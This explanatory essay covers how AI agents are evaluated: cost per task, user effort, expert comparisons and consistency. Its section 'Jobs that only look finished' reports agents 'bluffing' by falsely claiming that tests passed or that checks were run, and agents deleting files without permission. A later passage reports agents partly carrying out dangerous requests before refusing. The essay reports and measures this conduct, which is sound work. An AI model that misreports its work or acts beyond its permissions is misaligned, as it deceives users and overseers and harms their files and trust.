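In August 2026 Arena added the price of a task to the ranking. To calculate that price, Arena has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to rearrange a piece of sheet music for the violin and spends four turns on details. The task ends when the agent delivers the final version and the user moves on.

Later tasks in a session cost more because the model has to process everything that came before. Suppose the first task costs \$1, the second \$2, and so on. A model that users abandon after two tasks costs \$1.50 per task on average, while one good enough to keep them for six costs \$3.50. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks in a session, which lowers the better model's average to \$2. It still looks more expensive than it should, but the gap shrinks from \$2 to \$0.50.

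These are some results from the Coding Index:

| Model and effort setting | Index | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | $8.60 | 26.4 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | $2.17 | 17.1 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1,232 | $0.80 | 6.5 minutes |

All four are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no cheaper model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) isn't, because it scores 1,263 at \$16.98 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher at \$2.17. Whether Fable 5.2 is worth an extra \$24.51 per task over Opus 5.5 depends on the job, and a reader can't judge that from a ranking that leaves out prices.

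Cost per attempted task is also lower than cost per finished task. In the experiments in *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, failed runs cost 20–54% more than successful ones. Suppose a success costs \$1, a failure costs \$1.30, and the user notices every failure and tries again. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then costs about \$1.14 per finished task, and one that succeeds half the time costs \$2.30.

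### What the user has to put in

The user's own effort is a cost too, and it doesn't appear on the bill. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured it by the length of the conversation:

$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{agent tokens}$$

The agent's words count half because reading is usually faster than writing. Quality, $Q$, is an LLM judge's score for the finished work on a rubric for that kind of task. A session's productivity is

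$$P = z(Q) - z(C)$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same kind of task.

The researchers applied this to 184 sessions in which people planned a trip, analysed a table or summarised related research with an agent, and to 42 in which people made a chart with GPT-5.1. Among the travel plans with top marks, usage ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a difference of about 70 times. A measure of task success would give the sessions at both ends of that range the same score.

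Weighting quality and effort equally is a judgment call. Under this formula, an excellent plan that took a lot of work ($1 - 1$) and a poor one that took very little ($-1 + 1$) both score 0, though many travellers would prefer the excellent plan. Imai and colleagues tried other weights, and their main findings held up.

Longer sessions tended to produce better research summaries (correlation 0.55) but worse charts (−0.48), so a developer who penalised length on every task would discourage some useful work.

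Imai and colleagues then asked whether users' ratings could replace the formula. If users care about effort, then among sessions of equal quality the costlier ones should get lower ratings, which would show up as a negative correlation:

| What users rated | Sessions | Correlation with cost, at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 184 | −0.24 |
| Quality of the outcome | 155 | −0.04 |
| Communication | 41 | −0.14 |
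| Speed | 42 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness | 42 | +0.13 |
| Confidence in the result | 42 | +0.41 |

Only satisfaction fell reliably as users' effort rose. Confidence went up, perhaps because people trust something they have worked hard on. The evidence on communication, speed and effectiveness is weak. With about 42 sessions, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations stronger than roughly 0.3 in either direction, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

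The ratings were also barely correlated with the judge's quality scores. Even the users' ratings of the outcome had a correlation of only 0.14 with those scores. Two of the researchers scored a sample of the work and mostly agreed with the judge, which suggests that the users' ratings were less reliable than the judge's scores. But users may also have valued things that the rubric left out.

Agents used the same number of turns per session to probe, for example by asking what the user wanted, in the most and least productive quarters of sessions. These turns made up 44% of agents' turns in the most productive quarter and 27% in the least productive because the productive sessions were shorter, and the formula gives shorter sessions higher scores by design. The difference in percentages therefore adds little further support for clarifying questions. An experiment that told some agents to ask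 early would be more convincing.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Controlled experiments can compare what people believe about an AI system with how much it helped them. Imai and colleagues cite one by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. If asked, many of those developers would probably have said they preferred working with AI.

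The experiment used tools from early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown may no longer exist. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed will probably hold up longer, because better tools don't obviously make people better at judging how fast they work.

Other experiments found large benefits. Imai and colleagues list trials in which AI sped up professional writing, customer support and programming, with the biggest gains among less experienced workers. In a trial with consultants, those who used AI for a task beyond its abilities did worse than those without it. Whether AI helps or hurts depends on the worker and the task, and people can't reliably tell which has happened from their own impressions.

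### Comparing finished work

GDPval, a benchmark that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, applies pairwise comparison to realistic tasks. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, and each requires a finished product such as a legal brief or a care plan. Experts in the occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one.

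The best model in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both figures count ties as wins, so they are higher than a win rate that counts a tie as half a win.

The experts are much better placed to judge than anonymous chat voters, and they see the whole product. But the score is still a win rate, so it doesn't show how much better the winning work was. Appearance mattered here too. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

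The human baseline also becomes less useful as models improve, because two models that both beat the professional nearly every time are hard to tell apart. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* still includes a version of GDPval, but as an additional evaluation outside the company's main index.

### Conversations without a task

Many conversations have no task that anyone could check. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Neither model had a task to complete in these cases, yet users picked a winner in 79% of them, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary, though some users may have preferred a friendlier greeting.

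Even in Agent Mode, 39% of tasks fall at least partly under Arena's Chat category, which includes creative writing and questions about personal life. When the task is to write a poem, the user's opinion may be the only thing to measure.

In other cases a result exists but comes too late. A student's exam is weeks after the tutoring session, and asking the student again later has the problems already described for hindsight ratings. Conversation length can also be misleading here because, as Imai and colleagues point out, giving a student the answer straight away keeps the conversation short but defeats its purpose.

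### Jobs that only look finished

An agent can also get a task marked as successful by claiming to have finished work that it left incomplete. Arena's researchers noticed this in June and called it "bluffing". For example, a user who believes an agent's false claim that the tests have passed will click "approve".

In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate ranking for such behaviour, the Arena Alignment Index. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists the index's three signals as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The index covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. Arena reports that newer generations of models do better, but that even the best still sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran.

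Measuring rare failures takes a lot of data. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model had about 3,300. A failure that happened three times in 3,300 sessions could have a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 400. A company that runs a million sessions could therefore expect anywhere from about 200 to 2,500 such failures.

The final reply can hide a failure too. On 3 December Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight agents, based on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. Each agent received every request five times in a sandbox with no internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the agents complied in about 15% of runs on average. In 29.5% of cases, an agent refused only after it had taken a first step, so a voter who read just the last message would have seen a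 refusal.

### Getting it right every time

The safety ranking also shows that a single run can miss dangerous requests that an agent sometimes complies with. On average, the agents complied with 28.8% of the dangerous requests at least once in five runs, almost twice the single-run rate. For MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the most compliant agent, the rate rose from 44.2% in a single run to 68.3% over five.

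How much a result changes with repetition depends on how the failures are distributed across requests. If M3.1 Flash had been equally likely to comply with any request, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of them. It did so with only 68.3%, which means that it refuses some requests quite consistently and complies with others repeatedly.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary accuracy. A model that is right 97% of the time might always fail on the same 3% of questions and always get the rest right. Or it might have a 3% chance of failing on any question, and so would get a given question right ten times in a row only 74% of the time. Both models have the same average score, but a user who hands over the same kind of job every day would find the first much easier to work with, because its failures are predictable.

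A single pairwise vote can't reveal this kind of inconsistency, because the voter sees only one reply from each model. Over thousands of votes an erratic model will lose more often, but it can have the same win rate as a steady model that is slightly worse on every prompt.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures consistency separately from success. It covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, and its researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) and robustness to faults and rewording. Princeton's *Methodology* excludes safety from this average, so an agent can't make up for a harmful action by being consistent.

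The reliability an assistant needs depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every change can tolerate an assistant that sometimes fails. Princeton's *Key Findings* calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for an agent that manages a database by itself.
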